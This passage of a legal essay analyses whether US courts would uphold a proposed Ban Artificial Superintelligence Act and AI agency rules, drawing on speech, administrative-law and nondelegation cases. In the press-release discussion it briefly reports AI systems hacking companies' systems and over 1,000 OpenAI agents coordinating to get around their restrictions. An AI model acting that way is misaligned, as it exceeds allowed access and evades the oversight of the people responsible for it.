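Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A developer does not know how a model will answer a given question, so in Salib's view the answer does not communicate anything the developer meant to say. Unlike with source code, nobody can learn the author's ideas by reading a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

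Courts could also accept that a model is partly speech and still let the government regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for decrypting DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at the program's function. Courts seem most likely to take this approach to an AI ban. A researcher who publishes a model's weights with a paper about them has a fairly strong claim to be speaking, a company training a model has a weaker one, and a company whose AI agent breaks into a computer has almost none. A court that wanted to avoid deciding whether these activities are speech could assume that some protection applies and test the law under intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*.

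### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, place a moratorium on other advanced models until the government is ready to regulate them, and then require a license.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition was broader in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains,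 a test that some existing chatbots would arguably have met.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

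The moratorium would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would affect work at a scale that leading companies reached more than three years ago. The moratorium would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That depends partly on Congress funding the department and the Senate confirming its leaders, so a pause meant to be temporary could last for years without anyone finding that the models were dangerous.

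After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could also order a dangerous system taken offline, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorization and forfeit assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty." Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the sponsors compare these terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

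### What a court would require of it

If a court applied rational-basis review, the Act would almost certainly survive. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and a legislator could rationally believe that a machine more capable than people might escape human control. Congress would not need to find this likely, or even hold a hearing on it.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to produce evidence. The sponsors set out much of their factual case in a September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes an incident, which became known in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around their restrictions. The release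 says that AI has helped create new viruses, and the sponsors infer that AI could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions of people.

These claims differ in strength. The hacking incidents have already caused harm, and the companies responsible admitted them, so they would easily meet *Turner*'s requirement that the problem be "real". They support restrictions on systems that can hack, but are weaker support for a permanent ban on any system that outperforms people in most domains, because such a system might be better at chemistry and law without being able to break into anything. The inference from a new virus to tens of millions of deaths assumes several things, including that the virus infects humans and that someone could produce and spread it.

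Congress can write its evidence into a bill as findings. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text of a separate March 2026 bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, bases its findings partly on statements by industry leaders. It cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who says the AI revolution will be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution, and Bill Gates, who predicts that people "won't be needed for most things". These statements show that the people closest to the technology expect drastic change, but they are forecasts by people who may gain from making their products sound powerful. A court that wanted substantial evidence would look for the data behind them.

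The government would also have to show that the Act would materially reduce the danger. Opponents have a good argument here, because a superintelligence built in another country could threaten Americans too. Casar has acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. To address this, the bill directs the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements. A court might accept that, since *Turner* does not require a law to remove the whole problem, and American companies are among the world's leading developers.

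Different parts of the Act might also face different standards. The compute threshold is content-neutral, because the number of operations in a training run does not depend on what the model expresses. A ban on models that can help design weapons looks more like a restriction on particular information, so challengers would ask for strict scrutiny, but they might still lose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on training and advising terrorist groups but upheld the ban, giving weight to the government's judgment about national security.

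The approval requirement could also be harder to defend in court if releasing a model is speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before they were shown only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film and carried the burden of proof there. Applicants for a license usually carry that burden themselves. The Court has been less strict about permit requirements that don't depend on content, so the outcome would depend on what the department examined before approving a release.

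### Is the crime clear enough?

A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. Courts strike down laws that fail this test as void for vagueness, however strong the evidence of danger.

The first definition of superintelligence does not specify whom a model should be compared with or which tests should be used. A model that outperforms the average adult on 80 of 100 cognitive tests, but specialists on only 30, exceeds "human cognitive performance" in most domains if compared with an average person but not if compared with an expert. The result also depends on who chooses the tests, since a list with 50 kinds of mathematics and one kind of conversation would favor the model. Specifying a comparison group and a set of tests would solve much of this problem, although developers could then train a model to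 score just below the limit.

The second definition is fairly clear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it could, using indirect evidence such as the system's ability to hack or to plan over long periods, and a jury would have to decide whether those abilities together would be enough.

On its own, the phrase "could lead to" would be the easiest part of the Act to challenge as vague, since almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. The Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) partly because it left unclear how much risk a crime had to pose. The list of six traits makes the Act more definite than that, but some of the traits are also open to interpretation. Reason notes that people could argue over whether AI "greatly" accelerates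 research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. "Automate" is also unclear, because it could mean automating one step of research or all of it.

The sponsors seem to think that current models already qualify. In their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they assert that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the Act would outlaw AI that frontier labs have today. That reading of the text is plausible, although a court would give a press release little weight. This reading also weakens those labs' vagueness argument, because people whose conduct a law clearly covers generally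 cannot challenge it for being unclear to others.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so that standard would protect a developer who tested carefully and was surprised by the result. The developer would lose that protection once the tests revealed a banned trait, because it would then knowingly possess an illegal system. It would need a lawful way to hand the system over, alter it or destroy it. The sponsors plan for the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the precursor ban would be fairer with an explicit grace period for developers who report what they find.

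### Majorities and facts

The democratic argument for a political ban is that the people who would bear a risk should decide whether to accept it. Sanders says the future of humanity "cannot be left in the hands" of a few company owners. Casar adds that letting companies make commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Scientists can estimate a danger, but neither they nor judges have special authority over how much danger other people should tolerate. Requiring proof before a ban also has a political effect, because the companies' own choices stand until someone supplies it, whereas voters can at least remove legislators who ban too much.

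One objection to deferring to legislatures is that majorities make factual mistakes, and organized interests help them do it. In 1923 Congress, lobbied by the dairy industry, banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat, after finding that it was harmful to health. The Supreme Court upheld the ban under a deferential standard in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), but added that a challenger could later show that the facts behind a law no longer held. A manufacturer persuaded a federal court of this in 1972, by which time similar imitation milks were legally on sale. The unjustified ban had lasted for decades, and the deferential standard had given Congress little reason to reconsider it.

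This argument counts against laws that rest on a mistaken fact, but legislatures also make mistakes by allowing things that turn out to be deadly. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus takes a position between the two sides. He supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, possibly for years, but opposes a permanent and unilateral ban. He was responding to the bill's announcement, before its sponsors published the text. His distinction between temporary and permanent measures is still useful, because a decision that people must renew, unlike a permanent ban, gives them an occasion to correct the facts. However, some researchers inside the companies think no foreseeable evidence would make superintelligence worth the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill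 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who expects the current path to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity" and supports the ban.

The Act will probably not reach a vote in its present form. It remained in committee after its introduction and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers, but Casar now favors starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thinks this bill might attract Republicans. It would need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past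 a Senate filibuster and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

A narrower bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, which the current text mentions only once, without a definition. The election gives Democrats control of committees that can call developers and independent evaluators to testify before anyone drafts that bill. Rational-basis review would not require those hearings. But if a court later decided that the ban burdened speech, the hearings would supply the kind of evidence that the government had to spend another 18 months assembling in *Turner*.

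## What must a regulatory agency prove before it acts?

When no constitutional right is at stake, a court will uphold a ban enacted by Congress if it can think of a rational reason for the ban. A federal agency that issued the same ban would have to show that a statute authorized it, publish its evidence, answer objections and defend its stated reasons in court. How much the agency would have to prove depends mainly on the statute's wording.

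### From the statute to the courtroom

The rule that cut lead in American gasoline illustrates the steps. In 1970 Congress authorized the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or prohibit fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA announced in early 1971 that it was considering limits on lead. A year later it proposed them, published a supporting scientific document, took written comments for a total of 120 days and held hearings in three cities. The D.C. Circuit recounted this history in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

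The comments led EPA to change its argument. It concluded that nobody could say exactly how much airborne lead was dangerous, because people also take in lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. In January 1973 it proposed the limits again, now arguing that lead from cars added significantly to people's total exposure, and took comments for another 60 days. After a court ordered it to reach a decision, EPA issued the final rule that November, with a third scientific document and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Refiners and makers of lead additives then sued. A panel of judges struck the rule down in 1974, but the full court upheld it in 1976.

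The evidence and comments an agency gathers this way make up the record. A court normally judges the rule on that record and on the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule. Judges will not supply better reasons for the agency, though they may do so for Congress.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, judges set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To pass this test, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a reasoned explanation that connects the facts to its choice. The Supreme Court gave the test its modern form in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had canceled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Court held the cancellation arbitrary because,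 even if detachable belts did little good, the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. Because the test also covers repeals, an AI agency could not drop a safety standard under a new president without giving good reasons.

Some statutes, including those on workplace safety and toxic chemicals, require "substantial evidence" for a rule, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion after considering the contrary evidence in the record. The agency can win even if most of the evidence favors its opponents. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, treated this test as stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules, held in a 1984 opinion by Antonin Scalia that the two tests require the same factual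 support. Whether a "substantial evidence" statute requires more of an agency can therefore depend on which court hears the case.

### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

Benzene, a chemical found in gasoline and many solvents, causes leukemia at high exposures. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed up to 10 parts per million (ppm) of it in workplace air, and in 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million, then spend roughly $200 million in the first year and $34 million a year after that. The new limit would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

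OSHA had little evidence that 10 ppm of benzene was dangerous. In one study of 594 Dow Chemical workers, three died of leukemia when 0.2 deaths were expected, and none of them seemed to have worked with more than 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably encountered other suspect chemicals and no workers with much higher benzene exposure had died of leukemia. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

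The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, as no opinion won a majority in full. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving or breathing city air unsafe. Before changing the limit, OSHA therefore had to find that benzene at 10 ppm posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it.

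The plurality put the burden on OSHA to prove that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant and act to reduce it. The plurality left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

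"More likely than not" described how sure OSHA had to be that the risk was significant. The harm itself could be improbable. For example, if OSHA treated a one-in-a-thousand lifetime chance of death as significant, it had to be more than 50 percent sure that the chance was at least that high.

OSHA also did not need to calculate an exact probability or offer anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientists, even if they risked overprotecting workers. Only three justices signed this part of the opinion, but OSHA and the lower courts have since followed it.

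OSHA might have won by using its opponents' numbers. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures caused at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that would be 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and offered none of its own. The U.S. Supreme Court said it could not uphold the exposure limit based on findings that OSHA might have made but had not.

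Four dissenting justices thought that the significant-risk requirement had no basis in the statute and that Congress had meant OSHA to protect workers even when nobody could measure the danger. Their concern about delay was reasonable, because workers waited nine years before OSHA adopted the same 1 ppm limit again in 1987. But the 1987 rule included a numerical estimate of the leukemia risk, which shows that OSHA could meet the Court's requirement once it tried.

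An agency that finds a significant risk can sometimes regulate it without showing that the rule is worth its cost. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to compare costs with benefits when it limited cotton dust, because Congress had already told it to protect workers as far as feasible.

### Lead and the word "endanger"

In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit held by five votes to four that EPA could regulate lead in gasoline without proving that lead from cars, by itself, had harmed people. The statute covered fuel additives that endanger health, and the court reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it, so EPA could act before anyone was hurt. Another section of the same law let EPA set national air standards only for pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, which the court read as requiring actual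 harm. Since Congress had worded the fuel-additive section differently, the court did not require the same proof there.

The companies then argued that harm must at least be probable. The court replied that danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a small chance of a great harm can be enough. It gave no formula for combining the two. If we multiply them, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of a thousand deaths, because the expected toll is 100 deaths in both cases.

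The court accepted that EPA could not run the ideal experiment. Nearly everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. EPA could therefore draw conclusions from incomplete data and from suspected relationships between facts, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

The judges also let EPA consider lead from all sources together. If lead from the air raised a person's blood level to 30 micrograms per 100 grams, which the court treated as harmless by itself, and food added another 30, the total of 60 would be dangerous. EPA could regulate neither source if it had to consider each one alone.

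Weak evidence can affect the remedy as well as the decision to regulate. *Ethyl* drew on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which another appeals court considered a company that dumped asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The theory that swallowing the fibers caused cancer was medically respectable but unproved. The court required the company to stop but gave it a reasonable time. EPA similarly phased in its limits on lead over five years.

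The different results in *Ethyl* and *Benzene* come partly from the statutes. EPA's statute used the words "will endanger," which allowed the agency to judge uncertain risks, whereas OSHA had to show that a workplace was unsafe. EPA also did better work, finding a significant risk and explaining the finding in three scientific documents. OSHA just assumed that the risk was significant, so even a precautionary statute might not have saved its rule.

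### Thirty-five years to ban asbestos

An agency can have strong evidence of harm and still lose in court. Asbestos dust causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs. In 1979 EPA began considering restrictions on asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which lets it regulate chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". An expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 EPA issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later.

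In *Corrosion Proof Fittings* the Fifth Circuit threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic, but TSCA at the time required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately. AIA/NA, an asbestos industry group, quoted the court's conclusion that EPA had not given this requirement enough weight. EPA had proved that asbestos was deadly, but it also had to show why milder measures would not be enough.

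EPA also made a procedural mistake. For some products, it based the expected benefits on "analogous exposure" estimates, which assumed that people would breathe about as much asbestos as they did from similar products. It disclosed this method only after the hearings had ended, when the companies could no longer challenge it. The court held that the public must have a chance to criticize evidence this important before the agency relies on it.

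Rothschild (2024) calls the statute "a dead letter" after this defeat, because EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. Congress amended the law in 2016. As Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains, the amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA must still consider costs when it chooses a remedy.

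In March 2024, EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still used in the United States, 35 years after the first ban. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency told a court it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan the next month after an outcry, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the remaining lawsuits because neither the industry groups nor the unions and health advocates had proved that the rule injured them or their members. The rule stays in force, but the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) notes that the judges never decided whether the rule was lawful.

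EPA has linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year. Most of them cannot be blamed on the 1991 decision, because asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure and EPA expected the 1989 ban to save about 200 lives. The decision may have done more harm by discouraging EPA from banning other chemicals.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

From 1984 to 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The change could have weakened *Ethyl*, because the D.C. Circuit had given "great deference" to EPA's interpretation of "will endanger".

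So far the D.C. Circuit has reached a similar result without deferring. In August 2026 it upheld EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous substances. The statute covers substances that "may present substantial danger". The court read "may" to mean that EPA did not need certainty, but it required a risk that was "serious and real, not hypothesized", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous* (2026). A commentary from the American College of Environmental Lawyers calls the decision an unqualified affirmation of EPA's power to regulate under uncertainty and stresses that the unanimous panel included Neomi Rao, a prominent skeptic of regulation. However, the companies had not disputed that the two chemicals may pose a substantial risk, so the court did not have to decide a hard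 scientific question.

Courts still defer to agencies on scientific facts. In the leading case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. This was a prediction, because nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Since the deference in that case helped an agency that wanted to allow an activity, an AI agency could expect similar deference whether it predicted that a model was safe or dangerous.

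*Loper Bright* did not overturn this rule. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024) reports that the D.C. Circuit again promised "extreme deference" to EPA on scientific questions in August 2024. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2025 that review of agency fact-finding remains deferential, but it ruled against EPA for classifying parts of Texas as violating a sulfur dioxide standard on what the court considered "sparse and suspect evidence". Business Law Today's *5th Circuit Establishes New Standard for EPA on Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* reports that the judges thought EPA should have called the areas unclassifiable or explained why their status was clear.

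It is harder to say how courts will treat a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which mixes facts, law and values. In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* (September 2026), the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's 2024 rule under the amended TSCA on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that can kill people who inhale too much of it. The court called unreasonable risk "a prudential baseline set by the statute", not a factual finding, so it owed EPA no deference on the point. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* reports that the court also said TSCA does not authorize a precautionary approach.

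The judges then examined EPA's evidence closely. EPA had based its short-term exposure limit of 16 ppm on a study of 12 people, although other studies existed and OSHA allowed 125 ppm. It had assessed the chemical as a whole, but the court required a separate judgment about each use. It had also assumed that workers wore no protective equipment, despite evidence in the record that many did. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) adds that the court would not accept a ban on most uses without substantial evidence that it was necessary.

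*East Fork* conflicts with Chief Justice Warren Burger's view in *Benzene* that, once OSHA had considered the evidence, whether a risk was significant was a policy judgment for the agency. *Loper Bright* gives Burger's view some support, because under that decision Congress can leave an agency flexibility by using words such as "reasonable". If judges decide for themselves how much risk is unreasonable, they make some of the decisions about acceptable risk that Congress probably meant to leave to the agency. But the word no longer limits the agency's power if judges defer completely, because the agency can then call almost any risk unreasonable.

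Courts in other circuits do not have to follow *East Fork*, and two of those circuits have pending cases about other chemicals. EPA also defended the rule less strongly than usual. In May 2025 it told the court that it would no longer support two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

### An agency told to prevent unreasonable AI risk

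Suppose Congress tells a new agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" from frontier models but does not define the phrase. The agency wants to forbid the release of any model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Opponents would first argue, under the major questions doctrine, that Congress had not clearly given the agency so large a power. If the agency won on that point, it would still have to justify the rule.

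The agency would need to say which models and which uses create the risk. A rule could cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A court that followed *East Fork* might accept the threshold as a way to choose which models to test, but it would be less likely to accept the threshold as proof that all uses of those models are unreasonably risky, since the same model might help with both virology and tax returns. Congress could avoid part of this dispute by writing the threshold into the statute, where it would be harder to challenge but also harder to update.

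The agency would also have to connect the model's capability to actual harm. A capability evaluation can show that a model answers virology questions better than most experts, but the agency would also need evidence about whether beginners could use the answers in a laboratory, how many people might try and what else would stop them. OSHA had a similar problem with benzene. It had evidence of leukemia at high exposures but only assumed a risk at 10 ppm, and it lost in court for that reason.

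The agency would then have to estimate the size of the risk, at least roughly. Suppose it decides that a model poses a significant risk if it adds at least 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the agency has good evidence of a 60 percent probability that the added risk is at least that large, it has met the Benzene standard, even though it thinks the epidemic is very unlikely in any given year. If the probability is only 40 percent, it has not. Under a statute like the one in the PFOA case, which covers substances that "may present substantial danger", the agency could still argue that a 40 percent probability makes the risk serious and real. Congress could therefore change the outcome by changing a few words of the statute, without new evidence about the model.

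Safeguards would probably count in the developer's favor. In *East Fork* EPA had to consider the protective equipment that workers actually wore. By the same reasoning, an AI agency would have to consider filters that block questions about viruses, if the record showed that they worked. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined the models it covered by their capabilities, regardless of safeguards. That was sensible for a rule that only required reporting, because safeguards can fail or users can remove them. To ban a model on the same basis, an agency would need evidence of such failures.

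*Ethyl* suggests that an agency could consider the combined risk of similar models, unless its statute required it to judge each one separately. If ten similar models together made an attack much more likely, each developer could still truthfully say that removing its model alone would change little because the others would remain available, just as each source of lead could seem harmless by itself. The agency would also need evidence that its rule would reduce the total risk, which would be difficult to get if people could easily switch to a foreign model that the rule did not cover.

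The agency would have to explain why it chose a ban. *State Farm* would require it to consider obvious alternatives, such as releasing the model without its virology skills or giving full access only to approved laboratories. A statute like TSCA would also require it to consider what people would lose under a ban, including any medical research the model would have helped.

Secrecy could make it hard for an agency to prove its case. Publishing a test that shows how to make a virus could help an attacker, but the asbestos case shows the danger of relying on evidence that the public has not had a chance to criticize. The NSA's classified cyber criteria would be a poor basis for a binding rule because the public could not criticize them either. The agency could probably keep its test questions secret if it published its scoring method and overall results.

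Even a well-prepared agency might be too slow. EPA took almost three years to finish its lead rule after first announcing it, and ten years to issue its first asbestos ban. Lead and asbestos didn't change during those years, but AI developers would have replaced the models that the agency tested. The agency would do better to set a general test in advance and apply it to each new model. Justice Lewis Powell allowed for this in Benzene, writing that an agency's findings might rest partly on general policies if it had adopted them properly.

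The Benzene plurality also suggested that OSHA could monitor workers whose exposure was below the limit, and lower the limit if they became ill. An AI agency could likewise require incident reports and regular testing for models it allowed, and use the results to justify a stricter rule. Such monitoring works for harms that begin small, such as minor cyberattacks, but might give no warning of a single catastrophe. To guard against catastrophes, Congress could require developers to prove safety before release or let an official halt a model in an emergency.

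## How much of the decision may a legislature hand to an agency?

An agency told to prevent "unreasonable risk" from frontier models must decide how much risk is unreasonable, unless Congress has already done so. The U.S. Constitution lets Congress delegate much of that choice, but courts often refuse to assume that it has. German constitutional law requires parliament to decide whether to accept a dangerous technology at all, but lets officials decide how safe each installation must be.

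### What Congress may give away

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand it to anyone else. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked only whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

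In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court left the test unchanged. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries, but had set no numerical limit. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC charged companies 25.2 percent of their relevant revenue. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the FCC may not raise more than the subsidies need. Congress had also specified who should benefit and required the subsidized services to be affordable, widely used and essential to education, health or safety.

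Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. It has to give more guidance for rules that affect the whole economy than for a technical matter such as defining a country grain elevator. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that lower courts may develop this idea of proportionality further. A statute that only told an agency to prevent "unreasonable AI risk" would therefore invite a challenge, but it would very probably survive if it also named the harms, the models it covered and the factors to weigh.

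The Court came closest to applying the doctrine to acceptable risk in the Benzene case. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against OSHA's limit because he thought the statute's instruction to protect workers as far as "feasible" was unconstitutional. In his view, Congress had avoided saying whether the agency should tolerate some deaths to spare industry ruinous costs, a choice he thought elected representatives had to make. No other justice joined him, but Justice Stevens's plurality shared some of his concern. It required a finding of significant risk partly because, without one, OSHA's power might have been too sweeping to be constitutional.

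Congress has less freedom to give power to private bodies than to agencies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let producers propose prices that an agency could approve, reject or change. The FCC's fund survived a similar challenge because a private company prepared the financial projections but the FCC could revise them.

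The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers judge developers' safeguards. Under the July text of the U.S. House bill, an under secretary of commerce would have to find a verifier's benchmarks and methods adequate before licensing it. The under secretary would also have to revoke the license if models the verifier had verified fell short, unless the verifier had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. With that much supervision, the scheme looks more like the lawful coal arrangement than the unlawful one. It would be legally safer still if the under secretary could overrule a verifier's judgment about a particular model.

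### Could an agency halt training under a general safety law?

Even if Congress may delegate a power, a court can find that it did not do so. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a 2015 rule on carbon emissions from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA read "system" to include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar, and set limits that coal plants could not meet simply by running more cleanly. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly let EPA decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. The Court noted that EPA had found this power in a rarely used provision and that Congress had repeatedly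 declined to pass a similar program.

An agency that wanted to halt frontier training today would also have to rely on an old law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban consumer products that pose an "unreasonable risk of injury", but a training run in a data center is not a consumer product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power to stop "unfair" business practices that injure consumers. To stop a training run, the FTC would have to argue that building a model is unfair to consumers even though none of them has used it yet.

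Two pandemic cases suggest that this argument would fail. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's nationwide eviction moratorium, which was based on a 1944 law about measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In 2022 the Court blocked an OSHA rule that required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or take weekly tests. OSHA may regulate workplace dangers, but the Court considered Covid-19 a danger of daily life in general. By that reasoning, OSHA might protect a laboratory's employees from an AI system they work with, but it could not stop the training of a model to protect the public from dangers the model might later pose. The Court did not doubt in either case that the disease was dangerous, but strong evidence of a risk does not give an agency a power that Congress withheld.

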